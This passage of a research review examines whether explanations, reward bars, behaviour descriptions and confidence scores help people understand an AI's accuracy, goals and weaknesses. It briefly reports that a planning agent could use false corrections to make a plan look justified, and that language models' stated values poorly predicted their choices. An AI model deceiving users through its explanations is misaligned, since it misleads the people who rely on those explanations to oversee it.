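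The same team's newest analysis is more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help outperformed people working alone by a larger margin in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But this compares different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks, participants or AI quality. People can also do better just by agreeing more often with an AI that is better than they are. The researchers call the finding exploratory and do not treat it as evidence of cause and effect.

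Feedback may determine whether explanations help. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) returned to the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants learned the right answer after each decision. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments where they did. The researchers compared the performance of people working with an AI to that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, people working with the AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When participants got both, they did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty around that figure includes zero.

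This fits the idea that people can learn what an explanation reveals about an AI only if they find out when the AI was right. But none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Many of the results with feedback come from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who matched the AI's accuracy to people's, making it easier for the two together to outperform either alone. There, people who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well as those who also saw explanations. Berger and colleagues checked whether other features of the studies could explain the pattern, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they still recommend experiments that vary feedback directly.

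### Whether the learning lasts

If explanations teach people about an AI, the benefit should remain after the explanations are gone. A researcher could test this by letting two groups practise with the same AI, one with explanations and one without, and then giving both groups new advice without explanations, so that neither could use them to check it. If the first group rejected more of the wrong advice than the second, without also rejecting more of the right advice, its members would have learned something about when the AI fails.

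The experiments by Bansal, Han and Kim and their colleagues did not include such a test. Haag's meta-analysis also left out studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, to help them with later ones, so it cannot show whether such learning occurs. The experiment with Vicki, an AI that answered questions about pictures, came close, because some workers saw explanations only during practice. Those workers were no better at predicting Vicki's behaviour afterwards, but they did not have to decide whether to follow its advice.

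*Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that early explanations can affect later decisions. In its two experiments, experts in a field repeatedly made predictions and could hand any of them to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic delegated more often and more effectively than those who had not, mainly because they judged their own ability more accurately. The effect occurred mostly when the explanation showed that the AI reasoned differently from the expert, which made overconfident experts less sure of themselves.

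## What explanations tell people about an AI's goals and preferences

Before handing a decision to an AI, a person needs to know what it will try to achieve as well as how accurate it is. Suppose two hospital systems both estimate correctly that a patient has a 2% risk of a blood clot and that a night on the ward costs $1,000. One treats a missed clot as a loss of $100,000, so the expected loss from discharge is $2,000 and it recommends keeping the patient overnight. The other treats a missed clot as a loss of $20,000, so the expected loss is $400 and it recommends discharge. A doctor who knew everything about the systems' abilities, which are identical, still could not predict which one would send the patient home. Weld and Bansal count a wrong objective among the faults that tests can miss.

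An AI's objective also differs from what it has learned about its user's preferences. A travel assistant may have learned that a customer hates early flights and still book one, because its developer built it to find the lowest fare. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* therefore keeps the AI's goals separate from its estimate of the human's goals.

Some research on AI and values tests only how well a model estimates people's values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from their casual conversations with it. The participants then compared its chart of their values with one from a standard questionnaire, without knowing which was which, and 75% thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. This result doesn't show whether the participants understood the model.

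### Explanations as corrections to a person's model

The most exact account of how an explanation can convey a goal comes from research on AI agents that plan a series of actions. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, distinguishes three models:

- Mᴿ is the agent's actual model, which includes its goals and what it can do.
- Mₕᴿ is the person's mental model of the agent's goals and capabilities.
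- Mᵣᴴ is the agent's model of the person's goals and capabilities, which it uses to offer suitable help.

A plan puzzles people when it is the best one under Mᴿ but not under Mₕᴿ. The agent can then choose a plan that people expect, even if it costs more, or it can explain the plan by correcting Mₕᴿ. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call a set of corrections E complete if

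C(π, Mₕᴿ + E) = C*(Mₕᴿ + E).

Here C(π, M) is the cost of the plan π in a model M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in that model. The equation means that, after the corrections, the person can think of no better plan. The researchers look for the smallest set of corrections that achieves this.

They give the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm before moving. Suppose Fetch has to carry a block into the next room and leave the door shut. Someone watching is wrong about the robot's abilities, because they don't know it has to tuck in its arm, and about its goals, because they think it only has to deliver the block. Each action costs 1.

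| What the person learns | Plan the person then expects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | 3 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck arm, move, put down | 4 |
| The door must end up shut | Pick up, move, put down, shut door | 4 |
| Both facts | Pick up, tuck arm, move, put down, shut door | 5 |

Fetch's real plan has all five actions, so the smallest complete explanation has to include both facts. Knowing about the arm lets people predict that Fetch will tuck it on every trip, and knowing about the door lets them predict that Fetch will move a chair that is holding the door open.

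A person who only watches a robot may not be able to tell a limit on its abilities from a preference. A robot that drives around a pile of rubble may be unable to cross it, or it may be saving its battery. If it is saving its battery, it might still cross the rubble to reach an injured person.

The smallest explanation justifies one plan but can leave the rest of the person's mental model wrong. Fetch also has to lower its torso before moving, but tucking its arm does this automatically. If someone who knows only about the arm later learns that the torso must be low, they will expect a separate action to lower it, and the original plan will stop making sense. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot. A plan may also have several smallest explanations, and people do not find them equally valuable,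 according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020).

The method assumes that the agent knows what the person believes and that the person reasons perfectly from those beliefs. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that people are not perfectly rational. It also shows how an agent could use the same method to lie, since a false correction can make a plan look best just as a true one can. A person who finds a plan reasonable after an explanation may therefore understand the agent no better than before.

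In a follow-up with the same title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tried such explanations on 27 people. Each participant played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot and had a map that might be out of date. They saw the robot's route and judged whether it was the best one or only workable. Explanations listed relevant differences between their map and the robot's. Participants gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for getting an explanation.

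People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. The researchers did not compare them with people who had to judge the same routes without one, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The explanations corrected only beliefs about the map. The theory treats a mistaken belief about a goal the same way, but the experiment did not test whether people do.

### A game-playing agent and the rewards it expects

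Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested explanations that do reveal something about an agent's goals. Their agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had learned by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Each turn, it chose which of four objects to attack. It gained points by damaging enemies and lost points when friendly forts or cities took damage.

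Such an agent usually calculates one number, Q, for each action, which is the total future reward it expects from taking that action. The researchers trained theirs to calculate six parts separately:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a),

where s is the state of the game and a is the action. The parts cover the damage and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. People saw each part as a bar.

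The bars reveal the agent's preferences by showing what it gives up to get something else. Suppose the agent predicts 60 points from attacking a large fort and 50 from attacking a small one. These totals show only that it prefers the large fort. The bars might show that the 60 is 90 points for destroying enemies minus 30 for damage to friendly forts, and that attacking the small fort would not damage any friendly forts. An observer can then see that the agent will accept some harm to its own side for a big enough gain.

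However, a long bar can mean either that the agent gives an outcome a lot of weight or that it rates the outcome as likely. This agent expected large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit friendly units, and its estimates still reflected those mistakes although it no longer acted at random. Only eight people noticed that the agent was overestimating these penalties, and all eight had seen the bars.

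The 124 participants had no training in AI. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of four treatments: no explanation, saliency maps showing which objects had most affected the agent's calculations, reward bars, or both. For each of 14 decisions, people predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did and any explanation their treatment included. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

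Explanations improved people's descriptions of the agent. A description scored 100% if it said that the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than people who saw neither, and the published statistics imply a difference of about 23 percentage points. Across all the groups, people who saw bars did significantly better than those who did not. The benefit of maps was smaller and could have been due to chance.

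Some of this gain may come from participants repeating what they had been told. The researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which comes close to stating that the agent maximises its score. That idea was worth a quarter of the marks, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned it had seen the bars.

Predicting the agent's decisions is a stricter test, and the explanations did not consistently help people do it. People with reward bars, with or without maps, predicted five of the 14 decisions most accurately, and people with maps alone did best on another five. On three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. No group's predictions improved as the game went on. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent.

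The bars did seem to help with one unusual preference. The agent ignored enemy tanks, even one attacking a friendly city, unless a tank was the only enemy. None of its six kinds of reward was for destroying a tank, so someone studying the bars could notice that tanks were missing. People who saw bars predicted best at all three decisions involving an enemy tank. But at the hardest of these, only 19 people were right, 13 of whom had seen bars. If bars made no difference, a split at least that favourable to them would still occur about one time in twelve. About 62 people had seen bars, so roughly four-fifths of them failed to predict the agent's choice.

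The explanations also took effort to use. On a standard questionnaire, people with bars rated the mental demand about half a standard deviation higher than people with maps alone did. Those with both explanations saw up to 24 bars, each with five maps, and felt more rushed than the separate effects of bars and maps would suggest. People who saw only bars mentioned the current state of the game less often when explaining their predictions, so the bars may have distracted them from it. A simpler display may reduce the effort. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which grouping the features of a reward into broader concepts gave a good balance between understanding and workload.

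### Ranking an agent's priorities

Anderson and colleagues asked people to describe an agent and predict its actions. Later experiments asked people directly what an agent's top priority was. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained simulated cars with different priorities. One, the "Good Citizen", received 8 points for keeping to the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Another, "Fast and Furious", received 8 for speeding up and only 1 for keeping right. They also trained three agents with different priorities to play the arcade game Pacman.

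Reward bars helped people identify an agent's priorities in both settings. Showing important moments from the agent's behaviour, instead of common ones, helped only in Pacman. When two agents differed only slightly, people did better when they saw both the important moments and the bars.

The Pacman agents also show that even the true reward function can be a poor guide to what an agent will do. In the researchers' version of the game, a normal pill is worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20. An agent trained with these rewards still concentrates on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. The researchers had to watch full games and inspect the agents' estimates to find out what each agent preferred.

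In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) showed people the car's actual course beside the course it would have followed over the next few moments if it had started with its second-best action. If the car stays behind a slow lorry when it could have overtaken, a viewer may infer that the agent values something more than speed. In two experiments, people ranked the agents' preferences more accurately with both this display and the reward bars than with either alone.

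This is the best evidence that explanations can teach people an AI's goals, but the task was much easier than the one most users face. People only had to rank the cars' three possible priorities. A doctor who suspects that a system is weighing money against health has no list of possible priorities, and the system's explanation may omit the cost of a bed. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) also notes that there is no comprehensive way to assess people's understanding of a reward function.

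When a robot is learning what its user wants, its objective is its current estimate of the user's preferences, so explaining that objective lets the user correct it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 people corrected a robot that had learned the wrong reward. The reward improved on average when the robot explained what it had failed to learn, but not when people watched it act or had no guidance. However, much of the improvement came from the extra weight the robot could then give to the new demonstrations. When the researchers applied this weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanations may have done more to help the robot use people's corrections than to help people understand the robot.

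### Learning goals from behaviour

People can also infer an AI's goal from what it does, without being told its reasons. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) studied how a self-driving car could teach passengers its driving style by example. The simulated car's objective was a weighted sum of five features, such as its distance from other cars and how sharply it accelerated. Passengers needed only to anticipate how the car would drive in new traffic situations, not to learn the weights.

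Bayes' rule explains why some examples teach more than others. A cautious car and an aggressive one behave the same way on an empty road, so a passenger learns nothing about which one they are in. If the car speeds up and cuts in front of another, the passenger has strong evidence that it is aggressive, because a cautious car would rarely do that.

The researchers wrote a program that chose the examples most likely to lead an observer to the right objective. One example was enough for an observer who reasons perfectly, because every other candidate objective would have produced a slightly different path. Real people cannot see such small differences, so the researchers tried several models of imperfect observers. The best one assumed that people do not distinguish between paths that look alike.

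People recruited online watched the examples, then saw new traffic situations and picked the car's likely path from four options. They did significantly better with the examples chosen for an imperfect observer than with the single example chosen for a perfect one. But the examples chosen for an imperfect observer were not significantly better than eight examples from randomly chosen situations. The number of examples had almost no relation to how well people did.

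One-sided examples misled people. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, apparently assumed that it always cut in. They did worse than people who had seen no merging at all on situations where the car would merge behind. The researchers then made sure that the examples covered each kind of manoeuvre, and this version did beat the random examples. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers had made several comparisons, so it needs repeating.

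In principle, a verbal explanation could avoid the problem of one-sided examples. "I merge in front only if the gap is longer than 20 metres" covers both manoeuvres in one sentence. But an explanation helps only if it is faithful and the listener believes it. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared robots that told a human partner what to do with robots that explained their own behaviour. Commands were the most effective way to communicate the robot's objectives, and many participants doubted that the explanations were true. Huang and colleagues did not test a verbal explanation of the car's driving style, so their experiment cannot show whether one would have taught it better than examples.

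### The values of language models

Hardly any research tests whether people can correctly infer a language model's values from the reasons it gives. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on aligning AI with human values, identifies only two studies in which people examined or interacted with a system to judge how well its goals matched theirs. People's guesses about a language model's values are hard to check because the model, unlike a simulated car, has no short list of rewards to compare them with. Researchers could train a model to favour one value over another, such as privacy over convenience, then ask people to read its explanations and predict what it will choose when the two conflict.

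Measuring people's impressions is easier. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a questionnaire on how closely people feel an AI shares their values. In the study, 601 people completed it after seeing scenarios, including one in which a care robot enforces health goals set by its purchaser, against the wishes of the person it looks after. Researchers could use the questionnaire to test whether explanations make an AI's values seem closer to the user's, but not whether the user's impression of those values is accurate.

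A model's statements about its values can be a poor guide to its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared two rankings of 16 values for each model. One came from asking the model which of two values it prioritized, and the other from the actions it chose in a set of dilemmas. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. When the questions included definitions of the values, the correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.28 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the stated rankings were no useful guide to what these models chose. Both models are now old. A reason given for a particular choice may be more informative than a general statement, though such reasons were little help to the language models that Mayne and colleagues asked to predict choices in moral dilemmas.

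People may also misjudge which of a model's reasons mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read a model's reasoning and tried to identify which parts of the text depended on which others. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Even when a substantial majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40% of the time. The questions were not about values, but a reader who cannot tell which considerations affected a decision will struggle to tell which ones the model prioritizes.

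## Telling people directly where an AI is strong or weak

A hospital that knows its chest-pain system misses blood clots in recent travellers can tell its doctors so. The doctors then don't have to infer this weakness by noticing that the AI's list of reasons leaves out a patient's recent flight. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call a statement of how well an AI performs on a named group of cases a behaviour description. It tells people what the AI tends to get right or wrong, rather than why it produced an output. If such descriptions teach people an AI's weaknesses well, explanations matter most where nobody can provide one.

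### Accuracy for named groups of cases

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people online for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with descriptions of the AI's behaviour. Everyone judged 30 cases. The researchers made up the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but did badly on two groups of five cases each.

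| Task | AI right on 2 of 5 | AI right on 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

When one of these ten cases came up, people in the last group also read a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

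People with descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate on the reviews than people working alone, who scored 56%, and about 8 points more accurate on the birds. Descriptions brought no significant gain on satellite images, which people working alone already labelled correctly about 90% of the time. People who saw the AI's answers without descriptions did not significantly outperform people working alone on any task. However, people with descriptions did not significantly outperform people with only the AI's answers either, and this comparison isolates the effect of the descriptions.

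Descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two species apart, but many who saw the AI's wrong answers followed them. People who also read the description did about as well as those without an AI. Cabrera and colleagues think descriptions also helped by making people more willing to accept the AI's answers on the 20 ordinary cases, an effect they had not expected. This would make sense because the AI was 95% accurate on cases without a warning. But they do not report a significant difference on these cases between people with and without descriptions.

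The descriptions did not help people with the reviews that carried a warning, even though the task had only two possible answers. If an AI is right on about 20% of such reviews, the opposite answer is right on about 80%. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on the ten reviews with warnings and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants with descriptions got about 70%, less than the 73% they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. The researchers had told everyone with an AI that it was 90% accurate overall, which may have made the warnings harder to believe.

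The descriptions appeared beside the cases they applied to, so participants never had to remember them or work out which cases they covered. The experiment therefore shows more about people's decisions than about their mental models. In written comments, people in both AI groups mentioned the AI's weaknesses. One person who had seen no descriptions wrote that the AI was good at the main class of bird but might get the subclass wrong, which fairly summarizes both sets of errors.

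### Confidence scores and estimates of error

An AI can also show how reliable it is on each case without naming a group. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this. They asked 272 people to judge whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. An AI with 80% accuracy advised them. After ten practice cases, each person judged 40 more, and the AI got eight of those wrong. Participants learned after each decision whether they were right.

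One group worked without the AI, and another saw only its predictions. A third group also learned at the start that the AI was right 80% of the time. A fourth saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and a fifth saw its accuracy "for similar individuals".

To produce that last figure, the researchers trained a second model on the same records to predict whether the first model's income prediction was right. The second model was a decision tree, which groups people who match on a series of characteristics. The researchers then calculated how often the first model was right in each group. A participant might read that the AI was 82.5% accurate for people like the one in question.

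The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the first model was right, while assuming that the model was always right would have been 80% accurate. The tree can still be useful if it warns about a larger share of the first model's errors than of its correct answers.

Behzad and colleagues chose the eight wrong predictions so that the displayed figures gave a useful warning for four and false reassurance for the other four. The table shows each group's average score and how its odds of accepting the AI's advice compare with those of people who saw only the AI's predictions. A value of 2 means twice the odds.

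| Help shown | Average score | Odds of accepting right advice | Odds of accepting wrong advice with a low figure | Odds of accepting wrong advice with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

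Only the last two groups scored significantly higher than people without an AI, and they made one or two more correct judgements out of 40. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 80%.

Both kinds of figure made people more likely to reject wrong advice that came with a low number and more likely to accept wrong advice that came with a high one. These effects roughly cancelled out over all eight errors, so people did better mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. This balance depends on the researchers' decision to make half of the figures misleading, and a system that gave low numbers to more of its errors could help more. Telling people only that the AI was 80% accurate made them somewhat more likely to accept right advice. They also accepted wrong advice more often, but not to a statistically significant degree. An increase in both is to be expected, because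 an overall figure doesn't show which answers are wrong.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's accuracy for similar people helped users judge when to trust it slightly better than showing its confidence did, but the difference was not significant. They cite Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) as earlier evidence that confidence scores help people adjust their trust.

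None of this shows that people understood the AI better. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with statements such as "The AI knows its own limitations," or in how confident they were that they knew how it made its suggestions. Such ratings are a poor measure of a mental model, but participants also had little to learn from, because the display did not show what made the "similar individuals" similar. The researchers had considered showing the tree's questions but decided they would overwhelm people. Participants could therefore use the number for one person without learning what kinds of people the AI misjudged.

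### Teaching with selected examples

Training can give people a rule to use on later cases. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed a way to choose the examples for such training. They assume that a person facing a new case recalls similar cases from the training and does what would have worked there, or follows old habits if nothing similar comes to mind.

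Their program simulates a learner of this kind, starting with no examples. At each step, it adds the example and surrounding region of similar cases that would most improve the learner's results. It can also require that every case in a region call for the same choice between answering alone and leaving the answer to the AI, so that what the learner takes from the example also applies to similar cases. In a simulation with an image classifier, four examples raised an ideal learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%.

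Real people learned less in a study where 50 online workers answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on the others. For each of nine training questions, workers gave an answer and then saw the correct answer and the AI's. They then saw two contrasting examples, one inside the region and one just outside it, along with the words that best characterised the region. Finally, they wrote a rule, such as that the AI is bad at questions about films.

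Of the 50 workers, 25 wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that were about the type of question instead of its topic. One of the 14 decided that the AI was good at "people", when it was good at musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant.

Workers then answered 15 new questions, with their rules still on the screen. They could type an answer or leave the question to the AI, whose answer they could not see. The score measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. Workers with accurate rules averaged 62.8 out of 100, and those with inaccurate rules averaged 53.5. Some of this difference may be because careful workers both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. Trained workers overall averaged 58.2, almost the same as the 57.6 averaged by an untrained group that could see the AI's answers.

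Even workers with accurate rules made poor use of them. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, a score of 46.7, which is also the expected score on questions left to it at random. Workers with accurate rules scored 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI, with a margin of error of almost seven points. The training had not covered two of the topics, but following the rules on the other nine should have produced a far higher score. In MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?*, Mozannar says that people did not always follow their own rules, and the team did not know why. Workers may have left questions to the AI when they could not answer them themselves, regardless of their rules.

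### Descriptions compared with explanations

The same experiment comes closest to a direct comparison with explanations. Another 50 workers trained on passages in which LIME had highlighted the influential words. They also answered nine questions, got feedback and wrote rules, and then studied nine more highlighted examples. Only 14 of them wrote accurate rules, compared with 25 of the workers who had the selected examples, a statistically significant difference. But the workers with selected examples also saw LIME's highlights, so the result shows the value of adding well-chosen, contrasting examples to explanations. No group simply read a list of the topics on which the AI failed.

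A later experiment also combined lessons with explanations. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, asked people to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Everyone saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a box around the supposed light. A program searched for groups of photographs on which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. The program then looked for photographs that the description wrongly included or left out, and the language model revised the description. For example, it narrowed one description from highways at night to clear and uncongested highways at night.

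In training, people judged a photograph from each group, got feedback, and then read the description with advice to use or ignore the AI. Their accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 77.2% for people who had the AI but no training and 78.5% for people working alone. People who took a simpler course, with practice and feedback on examples chosen by another program but no descriptions, scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two courses is about the size of its standard error, so practice may account for much of the improvement.

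People who got written advice on each photograph but no lessons scored 81.4%, which was not significantly better than people who used the AI with neither. People who got both scored 79.9%, so more information did not lead to better decisions.

Other comparisons are less direct. Behzad and colleagues describe an experiment by Ahn and colleagues that varied how interpretable a model was and what people learned about its accuracy. Information about accuracy significantly increased trust, which is an improvement only if the trust is warranted. Interpretability did not reliably increase trust, and both factors had modest effects on performance.

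Behaviour descriptions most resemble explanations of a model's overall behaviour. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that these explanations improved understanding in some studies but only added to people's workload in others. They seemed to help more when people had to predict something, such as whether someone would reoffend, than when they could check the answer by reading a text.

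An experiment could settle the question by giving one group descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, another group explanations, a third both and a fourth neither. Everyone would use the same AI, then predict its errors on new cases without seeing the descriptions or explanations.

### Describing what language models can do

Mozannar and colleagues also tried their 2023 method on exam questions with GPT-3.5, but the lessons had no effect. People scored 75.0% without them and 74.4% with them. Everyone saw the model's one-sentence explanations, some of which included a statement that it could not answer. The researchers think people could already tell from these statements when to be careful.

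Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed. They began by asking whether a language model's errors form groups that are worth teaching, which they judge with two measures:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all of its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group.

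A group has high coverage if it contains many of the model's mistakes. The researchers considered a group worth a warning only if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which is one wrong answer for every two right ones.

In a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2%. GPT-4o's users would have less to learn, but knowing that one group would not warn them of the other 89% or so of its errors. As models improve, their remaining errors may be harder to sum up in a few sentences.

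Programs that look for these groups automatically often describe them badly. Stringham and colleagues rated how well each method's descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The method from the 2023 study never averaged more than 3.25. Showing GPT-4o a model's mistakes and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases. Its averages reached up to 4.47.

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the earlier study had measured the wrong thing, because a person may know that GPT-3.5 is likely to fail on a question and still accept its answer for lack of a better one. They therefore gave 20 people the 2023 lessons and asked them only whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 people were better at anticipating its failures. Many participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends.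 They judged the same questions before and after the lessons, and the study had no control group to show how much they would have improved anyway.

Some subjects had large losses that the average does not show. Correct judgements rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The researchers found that people had apparently matched the questions in these last two subjects to descriptions that did not clearly apply. In the terms used for the game with Marvin, the lessons produced mental models that were accurate for some subjects and over-generalised for others.

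*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, so a single accuracy figure may not describe it. For agents that act on a user's behalf, Bansal and colleagues (2024) list further questions a user might need answered, such as whether the agent can make permanent changes and whether the user can interrupt it safely. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and test results, but GPT-4's was more than 60 pages long. The researchers suggest that shorter notices within the product would serve casual users better.

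### What a useful description requires

People can act on a description of where an AI is strong or weak only if they can tell which cases it covers. They can do this when the description depends on the number of exclamation marks in a hotel review, which anyone can count. In the traffic-light experiment, everyone with an AI first read a card that gave its accuracy as 86% for photographs with no traffic light, 62% for those with one to four, and 90% for those with more than five. But participants were trying to find out whether there was a traffic light at all, so they could not know which figure applied.

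Descriptions also go out of date when the developer changes the model. Cabrera and colleagues argue that issuing new descriptions with each update can spare users from relearning the error boundary through their own mistakes. This works only if the developer repeats the tests and users read the new descriptions. Developers could instead repair the faults they know about, but Cabrera and colleagues note that repairs often need expensive new data and can cause failures elsewhere.

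Above all, somebody has to know about a weakness before they can describe it. Doctors recognised the pneumonia model's fault with asthma from the rule it had learned. A description of its behaviour based on past patients would have hidden that fault.
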